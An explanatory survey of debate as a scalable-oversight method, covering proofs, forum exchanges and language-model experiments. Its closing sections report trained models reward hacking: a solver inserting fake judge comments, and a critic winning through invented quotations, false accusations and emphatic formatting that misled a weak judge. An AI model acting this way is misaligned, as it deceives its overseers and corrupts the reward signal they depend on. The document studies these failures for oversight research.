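The published protocol specifies exactly how many answers the judge must collect when Bob stops the debate. The number is r = 192 × d² × log 100, where the logarithm is the natural one, about 4.605. For K = 1:

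- d = 150, so d² = 22,500.
- 192 × 22,500 = 4,320,000.
- 4,320,000 × 4.605 is about 19.9 million.

The judge accepts Alice's probability if it is within 1/(4d) of the observed share. In the caffeine example, that margin is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, so Alice would win if between 74.83% and 75.17% of raters saw a clear flaw. About 20 million raters would have to read the study.

| K | Largest error the judge accepts | Answers needed |
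|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 percentage points | 19.9 million |
| 10 | 0.017 percentage points | 2 billion |
| 80 (the evenly split vote above) | 0.002 percentage points | 127 billion |

The number of answers is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the program. Without a debate, real people could answer each of the program's questions once, and the result would be right at least two times in three. So even with K = 1, the debate saves human effort only if the program asks more than about 20 million questions.

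Proofs often use larger constants than necessary because they are easier to work with. With a sharper estimate of sampling error, about 1.5 million answers would give the judge the same 2% risk of a bad sample when the true share is 75%. That is still far too many answers for one disputed study.

A single yes-or-no answer would be useless here. The observed share would be 0% or 100%, both far from 75%, so an honest Alice would always lose. Even with 100 raters, the margin of error would be about 8 points on either side. If a developer accepted that margin, Alice could misstate her probabilities by several points at every step, and the theorem would no longer limit the effect on the final answer.

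The same applies when the oracle is a measurement. Each sample is a new run of the same experiment under the same conditions, so the proof requires millions of runs. Real experiments also carry other kinds of uncertainty, discussed later. If the result is practically certain to be the same every time, as when running a fixed program on a fixed input, the simpler protocol applies and one run is enough.

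Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the main theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Unlike the paper's version, the Lean version takes its random numbers from outside the debate. Its constants also differ, so the figure of 20 million applies only to the paper. They advise trusting the Lean constants when in doubt. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, which accompanies the code, the Lean proof shows that the protocol is correct, but it counts only oracle questions as taking time and doesn't cover memory use. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, a forum post announcing the code, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step."

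### What the guarantee leaves out

The honest debater must be able to write the whole argument in steps that people could judge, which keeps debate within the MA limit.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to answer the objection that some of an AI system's reasoning can't be put into steps people can judge. Under this widely held thesis, an ordinary computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, so the human version of the reasoning would be at most polynomially longer, though that can still be too long to write out.

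The debaters must also predict the oracle very accurately. With K = 1, an honest Alice needs to know each probability to within 1/1,200, or about 0.08 percentage points. Knowing that about three quarters of raters would call a study flawed isn't precise enough. In the proof, she estimates each probability by sampling her own predictions, which takes about 80 million samples per step for a program with a million steps. A model that could state the probability directly would avoid the sampling but need the same accuracy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this "may attribute too much power to these systems" and leave open whether a roughly correct oracle would be enough.

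Random sampling deals with disagreement between raters, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. If a study has a subtle flaw that only 20% of raters notice, the protocol treats 20% as the correct probability, and Bob would lose if he challenged that figure. In slides for a talk on the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave questions that judges systematically get wrong to future work.

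The theorem also proves only that a winning honest strategy exists, not that training would find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say only that training should produce an honest debater if it succeeds. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Equal ability matters less here, since the honest debater can beat a far stronger opponent as long as it can run the program and predict the oracle. But the protocol still needs a truthful model, because a false transcript passes if Bob never objects.

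Chen and colleagues therefore try to do without the second debater. In cryptography, a single untrusted prover can convince a much weaker checker that it ran a long computation correctly, but the methods usually need a full mathematical description of the computation, which human judgement lacks. A program that consults an oracle is harder to check, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every such program. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the checker has to check them all.

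They solve this by requiring the program to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle answers are wrong. If that share is 1%, a liar must falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the result, and 500 random checks would find at least one false answer more than 99% of the time. The liar might still change its record of the questions and answers after seeing which ones the checker picks. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues have the prover send a checksum at the start, a short code computed from the record, and later prove that the record matches it.

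Like Li and colleagues, they consider such a restriction natural when the answers come from people, and they suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. In debate with a fixed oracle, the program doesn't need to be robust, because Bob can point to the one wrong answer. With a random oracle, debate needs a similar restriction, the Lipschitz condition.

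## Prover-estimator debate, in which one side puts probabilities on sub-claims

Writing out the whole argument defeats obfuscation but gives up recursion, which let a debate reach one leaf of a huge tree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) keeps the recursion and changes the second debater's job. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true instead of having to find a false one, and Alice has to show that one of his figures is wrong. If nobody can locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument, Alice is now at as much of a disadvantage as Bob.

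### The rounds and the payoffs

The debaters first agree on how the truth of a claim follows from its sub-claims, for example that all of them must be true. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob states the probability that it is. A trusted random-number generator draws "true" or "false" with Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives a small opening reward.
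2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims. Bob gives each a probability in turn, and the generator marks it true or false with that probability. Bob may let each figure depend on the marks before it.
4. The agreed rule turns the marks into a verdict on the current claim, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the same amount with the opposite sign, and "about right" earns nothing.
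5. Alice picks one sub-claim. It becomes the current claim, Bob's figure for it carries over, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, the judge answers the current claim directly, and this answer takes the place of the verdict in step 4. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so she can't adjust it to suit the path the debate took.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Step 4 checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gave a claim a probability of 90%, but his probabilities for its parts imply only 60%. Alice then gains 0.3 points on average if she said "too high" and loses 0.3 if she said "too low".

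The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so a win late in the debate outweighs everything Alice lost earlier. The factor is 4/(ε(1 − ρ)), where ε and ρ (defined below) measure how well an argument tolerates small errors. If ε is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 40. In a debate with a single split, the opening reward is then 1/1,600 of a point, the consistency check is worth up to 1/40 of a point, and the final check is worth up to one point.

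In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post that summarises the paper, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain why the growing stakes protect an honest prover. Suppose Bob puts a low probability on a true claim. To stay consistent, he must also underrate at least one of its parts, and Alice picks that part. If he keeps underrating the parts she picks, the judge eventually contradicts him, and if he switches to accurate probabilities before then, he fails a consistency check. Either way, Alice wins a higher stake than any she has lost.

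### A false claim with one bad part in eight

Suppose Alice defends a claim that is true only if all eight of its parts are true. Exactly one part is false, and neither debater has any idea which. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess, and he would find the false part one time in eight.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives every part a probability of 7/8. By these figures, all eight parts are true together about 34% of the time, so he gives the claim itself a probability of 34%. His estimates are now consistent with one another, and the consistency check earns Alice nothing on average. She then picks a part for the judge to check. As far as she knows, it has a 7/8 chance of being true, as Bob estimated. If she says his estimate is too low, she gains 1/8 of a point seven times in eight and loses 7/8 of a point otherwise, which averages zero. Saying it is too high also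 averages zero. She is left with 34% of the opening reward, though a truthful answer that Bob agreed with would have earned her all of it.

Bob's defence works because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is. If she did, she could pick the false part, say that 7/8 was too high, and gain 7/8 of a point. This would also show the judge the flaw in her own argument.

Bob could try to deny her the opening reward as well by using conditional estimates. He can say that exactly one part is false, which means estimating 7/8 for the first part, 6/7 for the second if the first is true, and so on, down to zero for the eighth if the first seven are true. These estimates are consistent with a probability of zero for the whole claim. But under the published rules, the conditional estimate carries over to the next round. When the first seven parts come out true, Bob is committed to zero for the eighth, which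 is true with probability 7/8, so Alice gains by disputing it. The paper's illustration doesn't cover this case. Bob does better here by estimating a plain 7/8 for every part.

### Claims that can be split and arguments that survive small errors

The theorems apply to yes-or-no questions where both a "yes" and a "no" have a proof that someone could check step by step, with human judgement as an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such a question recursively decomposable if the following hold:

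- A simple program computes the right answer to a claim from the right answers to its q sub-claims.
- Each sub-claim splits in the same way, for d levels.
- Each claim at the bottom takes one question to the oracle, about a small piece of the proof.

Every question of this kind has at least one such decomposition, the halving method, in which both halves of the proof must be correct.

Two more conditions protect the honest prover. The first is that Alice can answer every sub-claim in the decomposition correctly, not just the main one. The paper calls the decomposition "provable" for her in this case. The second is stability. Let p be the true probabilities of the sub-claims and p′ any other set of probabilities, with every figure in p′ less than ε away from the one in p. The decomposition is (ε, ρ)-stable if

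|P(claim comes out true under p) − P(claim comes out true under p′)| < ρε,

where ρ is less than 1. So if Bob's estimates for the parts are all off by less than ε, the result for the whole claim moves by less than ρε. This resembles the Lipschitz condition with a K below 1, applied at every split.

With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, an argument is stable only if the result moves by less than 0.1. If a claim needs all eight of its parts and each part's probability falls from 100% to 80%, the claim's probability falls to about 17%, so the argument is far from stable. If the claim needs only a majority of nine parts, the same errors reduce its probability to about 98%, and the argument passes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that scientists writing a meta-analysis often make a similar check, dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

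### How the estimator defeats a delicate truth

Without stability, Bob can deny a true claim by being slightly wrong about many parts. The table shows what Alice earns if the claim needs every part to be true, Bob uses the same kind of estimate as before, and the judge checks the part she picks. With the stakes given above, the opening reward comes to 6.25 points in 10,000 debates.

| Claim that Alice calls true | Bob's figure for the claim | Bob's figure for each part | Alice's average total in 10,000 debates |
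|---|---|---|---|
| True, and Bob agrees | 100% | 100% | 6.25 points |
| False, with one of 8 parts false | 34% | 87.5% | 2.1 points |
| True, with all 8 parts true | 34% | 87.5% | 1,252 points |
| False, with one of 100,000 parts false | 37% | 99.999% | 2.3 points |
| True, with all 100,000 parts true | 37% | 99.999% | 2.4 points |

With eight parts, Bob is penalized heavily for dishonesty, because Alice knows that every part is true and gains 1/8 of a point whenever she disputes his 87.5%. With 100,000 parts, she can gain at most 1/100,000 of a point per debate, so Bob does better by denying the truth than by agreeing with it. Alice's honest argument then scores almost the same as an obfuscated one. To be rewarded for the truth, she has to find an argument that doesn't depend on every part.

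For a pull request, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this to mean supplying good test coverage. Bob may doubt that any single test proves much, but if the tests together make it likely that the code works, his doubts about each one no longer defeat the whole argument.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let n be the length of the question in bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose the depth of the debate so that the opening reward is worth 1/n of a point, and then prove two things:

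- Completeness: if the decomposition is stable and Alice can answer all its sub-claims, an honest Alice earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power.
- Soundness: whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most 1/n times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η. Making η smaller costs Bob more computation.

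Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice can't get a false claim rewarded by choosing a delicate argument full of questions that nobody can answer. If stability fails, true claims go unrewarded, which makes the method less useful. A developer could detect this training failure because Alice's average payoff would stay below a known threshold.

Because the reward is only 1/n, the researchers estimate that a developer would need to run a number of debates proportional to n to get a useful training signal. That is still far fewer than the nᶜ debates needed if Bob picked sub-claims at random in a tree with nᶜ leaves.

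Together, the two results describe a Stackelberg equilibrium, a game theory concept in which a leader commits to a strategy knowing that a follower will see it and respond as well as possible. Alice is the leader. An honest Alice can commit first because her strategy works against any Bob. Bob has to come second because the proof builds his strategy for one particular Alice, and it may not work against another. In practice, the researchers suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her.

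In every equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly. That bound is 96% when ε = 0.01, but only 20%, which is worse than guessing, when ε = 0.2 as in the examples above. A useful guarantee therefore needs a small ε and correspondingly steep stakes. The guarantee is also an average over the questions that come up in training, so Alice could meet it while getting every question about one rare subject wrong.

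### Building the estimator from the prover

Soundness depends on Bob being able to produce good enough estimates without much more computing power than Alice. Alice must be unable to tell his estimates from the truth, even if they are wrong. This condition comes from work on outcome indistinguishability by Cynthia Dwork and others. Consider any test that Alice could run with little computation on a question, Bob's estimates and a set of answers. Averaged over many questions, the test must give almost the same result whether the answers are the true ones or are drawn at random according to Bob's estimates.

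The proof constructs such estimates by repeated correction:

1. Bob starts by treating every pattern of answers to the q sub-claims as equally likely. There are 2^q patterns.
2. If some test built from Alice's strategy can tell his estimates from the truth by a margin of at least δ, the procedure moves his estimates a small step in the direction that the test indicates.
3. It adjusts the results so that they are still probabilities, then looks for another such test.
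4. When no test succeeds, it stops.

For example, if Alice can reliably spot that Bob is too pessimistic about functions with tests, the next step raises his estimates for those functions. This procedure is online gradient descent, a standard method in machine learning, and a known bound on its errors limits the number of corrections to a multiple of 2^q/δ². Each correction uses Alice's strategy, so Bob's finished strategy is a circuit made mostly of copies of Alice. It already corrects the mistakes she could reliably find.

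Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because every step compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it only to show that a small enough Bob exists, and training would have to find him some other way.

The size of Bob's circuit grows in proportion to q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η². The researchers treat q, the number of sub-claims per split, as a constant because it doesn't depend on the length of the question. But 2^(2q) is about 65,000 for eight sub-claims and over a trillion for twenty. In the theorem, q is at least of the order of (8/ε)ᶜ for an argument with nᶜ steps. With ε = 0.1 and c = 4, that is about 41 million sub-claims, and 2^(2q) has around 25 million digits. The equilibrium result also needs an η of about ε/n, which makes the circuit size grow roughly as n³. So even ignoring the constant,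 the protocol saves work only when the full argument has more than about n³ steps. The theorem proves that the obstacle Barnes and Christiano found is not absolute, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much computation a real debate would need.

### Stability from independent evidence

A claim that needs every part to be true can become stable if each part rests on several independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable circuits from unreliable components. The debaters replace each question to the human judge with many questions about separate pieces of evidence and take the majority answer. They repeat the voting at every level so that errors can't build up from one level to the next.

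The protocol needs a lot of evidence. If each level needs κ copies of the one below, a debate d levels deep needs κ^d pieces of evidence for every question in the original proof. With ε = 0.1 and a full argument of n⁴ steps, the formula in the proof gives a κ of about 90, so a debate three levels deep would need more than 700,000 pieces of evidence per question. Proofs like this aren't written to keep the constants low, but the amount of evidence would still grow quickly with depth.

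The evidence must also be independent. Each piece has to point the right way with high probability even when the judge knows what all the others show. Suppose three people check a function and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same errors, perhaps because they read the same misleading documentation, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more people who read that documentation doesn't help.

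The protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent, and questions to the oracle can't establish it. The researchers say that someone has to know this from another source, such as how the evidence came about, or debate it separately. This weakens the claim that stability matters only for usefulness. If developers use voting to make an argument stable and the evidence is correlated, the majority can support a false conclusion, and the protocol will reward Alice for defending it. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could even tell accurately whether they are independent.

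### Does it change the picture on obfuscation?

Barnes, who had described the obfuscated-argument problem in 2020, commented under the post that the technical work had impressed her. She didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed.

Pfau, who worked with Irving on the 2025 safety case sketch, asked why. He argued that if obfuscation now threatens only completeness, most people who had worried about it should change their minds significantly. He asked whether Barnes thought the proof's Bob was too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a judge could already be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples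 in the original post.

They disagree less about the theorem than about what the problem was. Prover-estimator debate can reward an honest argument with hard-looking parts if the argument is stable, so it does more than ignore suspicious arguments. But the honest argument that RSA-2048 has factors is a proof in which every step must be correct, and such a proof isn't stable as it stands. When Thomas Kwa, another reader, asked for examples of claims without stable arguments, Barnes pointed to all claims that rest on proofs of this kind. She read the definition of stability as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its parts, which excludes any argument where errors accumulate.

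Barnes hoped, first, that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice. Her recipe for building them may not work for arbitrary claims, and the people in her experiments might have avoided them by using more independent lines of evidence. Against this, she cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, where a model may know what a text means without having a compact argument for it. Her second hope was for a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would have known where to look for a flaw. In a primality proof, mathematical concepts let them quickly assess a proposed step, but they have no similar way to judge whether a range of possible factors contains an actual one.

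Irving replied to Kwa that the argument must be stable, compact and made of claims that Alice can answer. Without the last requirement, he said, a debater could rewrite a problem in an algebraic form that produces any amount of independent evidence on paper, but the evidence would consist of questions Alice couldn't answer.

Another reader, who posts as Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the proof assumes both can draw on the same knowledge, as two copies of one model would, especially if Bob can read Alice's reasoning. He accepted that a stronger or very different Alice could steer the debate in ways Bob couldn't defend against. Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as rating cheerful claims as more probable. He suspected that Alice, who writes the sub-claims and picks among them, could arrange for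 the judge's answers to contradict each other, so that Bob would lose whether he followed the judge or stayed consistent. Irving called this a big issue. He said that if people are biased, even a complete search of the argument tree could give the wrong answer, and better debate rules can address only part of that problem.

Barnes and Irving agreed that experiments were needed. Irving thought the studies since 2020 had been too small to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply and a high target for accuracy, as in her own trials. A study that only has to beat a baseline, by contrast, needs many cheap, shallow examples. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue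 about what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence could support that argument.

### Sampling in place of estimating

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol in 2026 for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim and states which sub-claims are true. Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. He has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but he doesn't have to estimate anything or know which sub-claims are doubtful.

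The researchers measure sensitivity exactly, using a quantity from query complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. Bob then picks sub-claims with probability proportional to their weights.

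If a claim needs all eight parts, a single error overturns it, so each part needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 8. Bob again has a one in eight chance of finding the flaw. In the example of 66 supporting papers out of 99, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers is enough. The sensitivity is then 66/17, or just under 4.

If the sensitivity is at most s at every level, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/s^d in a debate d levels deep. With three levels of 99 papers each and a sensitivity of 4, the full tree has 970,299 leaves, but a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. About 300 debates would catch it 99% of the time. If the arguments need every part, the number of debates rises to the number of leaves, so debate saves no work.

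Li and colleagues claim two improvements over prover-estimator debate. The first is that their guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. The second is that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each side's best choice whatever the other does. They expect training to reach such an equilibrium more reliably than one in which Bob must adapt to a particular Alice. Stability still limits their protocol, because of their lower bound for protocols that treat human judgement as a black box. They ask whether using Bob's own knowledge against Alice could help, but they have no protocol that does so.

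### A first attempt to train it

Like the proofs for written-out arguments, these theorems do not establish whether a model would learn the winning strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, not only on which answers a debate can certify.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages. They started both roles from the same 1-billion-parameter model and also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models acted as the judge, using a majority vote over several checks. Following the leader-and-follower structure of the theory, they updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth.

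Neither side learned much. The small estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's behaviour barely changed from the starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50% even though it could read the passage.

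Guan and Hou call this a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can find, but they don't consider it a refutation of the theory. Their experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that the models were too weak to split a question sensibly. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge's labels rather than through the game's payoffs, and their shallow debates contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test obfuscation. They recommend that a further attempt train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, then let the prover learn against it, and add hidden flaws only once ordinary training works.

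## Experiments with language models as debaters

The models that Guan and Hou trained could not split a question into sensible parts. Most experiments with language models use a simpler game, in which the debaters exchange a few short arguments and a weaker judge picks a side. These experiments test whether an opponent helps the judge, and the most recent ones also show what debaters learn when developers train them to win.

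### From pixels to short arguments

In the 2018 trial with handwritten digits, both debaters were already programs. Irving and colleagues found that the honest debater won more often when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start.

Commitment helps the honest debater because the liar has to defend one fixed answer. Suppose the picture shows a 4 and the liar has announced a 1, hoping that the long downstroke will look like a 1. The honest debater reveals ink far to the left of the downstroke, and the liar can't explain it. A liar who has announced nothing can switch to a 9, whose loop might have ink in the same place.

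Debaters are harder to hold to a position when they argue in prose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, worried that two models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position and differ only in wording, so they told each debater to keep to one line of reasoning. For example, a debater who has to argue that US policy in the 1970s merely supported research on supersonic aircraft must also maintain throughout the debate that such aircraft never existed.

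The first large studies of debate with language models came in 2024, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes their results as uneven. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Debate beat consultancy, the single-expert baseline, but by less when the judge could read the story too, so some of the gain came from finding the right passage and showing it to the judge. Kenton, Siegel and others tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, where the judge usually had the same information as the debaters. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. In both studies, the debaters used quotations or short arguments and never narrowed the dispute to a sub-claim.

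### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues then tried to find when debate helps a judge that can see everything. In their game, one model solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker model decides whether the solution is right. Neither side has to defend an answer it believes is wrong, and neither may change its position during the debate. The baseline is the same game without the critic.

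The experiments used 976 programming-competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The gains in the table are in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
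|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The two small changes are within the range of chance. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had nothing to add. The judge also became less careful. When the smaller gpt-oss model reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. In the other three pairings, the judges kept checking and used what the critic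 had found.

Where debate helped, it mostly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The rate at which they rejected correct solutions stayed about the same. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful if the verdicts are used for training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers will learn to give more of them.

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the largest Qwen model fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Five pairings are too few to separate the critic's advantage from other differences between the models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say in their paper that the judge's raw ability does not predict which pairings benefit. However, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post that they rewrote in June 2026, explains the pattern by a minimum level of ability in the judge.

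Further rounds made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. This is evidence against long free-text exchanges, at least for labelling answers, but not against recursion, because the extra rounds repeated the dispute without narrowing it.

Unlike the judge in the pull-request example, the judge in the programming debates could not run a test and had to decide from what it read. A critic could name an input on which it claimed the program would fail, and running the program on that input would have shown whether the critic was right. The researchers ran hidden tests only to score the judge's verdicts afterwards.

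A prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) comes closer to building a final check into the debate. It instructs each debater to list two to four concrete tests that would settle the dispute, such as checking for a broken requirement or a factual mismatch, and to mark each one as a pass or a fail. But the debaters fill in the results themselves, so a dishonest debater could falsely report a pass, and the judge would again have to weigh one side's word against the other's.

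### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on questions with no text hidden from the judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the wider topic, so the researchers could count changes of mind in both directions.

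| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

People clearly did better after a debate, while a single advocate did not help them. But they were still right less than 60% of the time, far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues had wanted. The researchers also say that the benefit carries over to related questions the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance.

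The model judges started much higher and had less room to improve, so the two groups are hard to compare. Some model judges improved and others got worse. Larger panels of models did no better than smaller ones. When copies of the same model discussed a question, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority, even if they had started out more confident. In panels of different models, the opposite happened. A developer who replaces one judge with several identical ones may therefore gain little and could make an error harder to correct.

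### Debate as a training signal

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but all the experiments above used models without further training. Radhakrishnan's early attempt at training in 2023 did not significantly raise judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain. The models in that experiment debated which of two answers to a question about a story was correct, and they had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

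Assigning sides to debaters can train them to help a judge, but it can't teach a model to give better answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) therefore let the first debater choose its own side. They were studying reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model supplies the reward. A model trained this way can learn which wrong answers the judge accepts and produce more of them, a problem called reward hacking.

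Their debate has four steps:

1. Alice receives a competition-style mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, writes a critique of the solution. The researchers limited it to 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

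The debaters were a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice with the same judge but without Bob, and separately with a reward based on the true answers.

At their best, the models solved 72.6% of new problems when trained without Bob, 74.7% with Bob, and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers, a gain of only about two percentage points.

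The larger difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, the judge's rewards kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell, because Alice had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge's verdicts kept matching the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task with no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than the two-point difference indicates.

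The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Alice alone quickly exploited this judge. Adding Bob slowed the exploitation, and giving Alice a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge without one. Rebuttals did not help the ordinary judge, as in Elasky's experiments.

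In another test, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Training her to win soon overrode the prompt, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because behaviour that comes from a prompt is easier to unlearn than behaviour acquired during training.

### How the critic exploits the judge

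Bob also learned to win without finding mistakes. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a blog post with the same title as the paper that accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this unless the rules restrict the players.

The word limit kept the game balanced, but it didn't make Bob honest. One version of his instructions was to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, whichever instructions he had. Some of his objections were sound, such as pointing out a skipped step, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations, falsely claimed that Alice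 had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capital letters, and the judge often believed him.

Much of this happens because the rules reward Bob only when the judge rejects Alice's answer, so honesty lowers his reward when the answer is right. Kenton and colleagues report that concurrent work by Wells and colleagues found the same behavior with a smaller model and easier problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless criticisms, and reward hacking got worse during training.

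Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may be dishonest. At deployment they keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's job is to put as much pressure on her as possible. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Their aim is narrower than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped that training to win would push both sides towards honesty. Their approach works only if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones often enough. They also worry that the word limit keeps Bob from explaining subtle mistakes, which are the ones a judge most needs help with.

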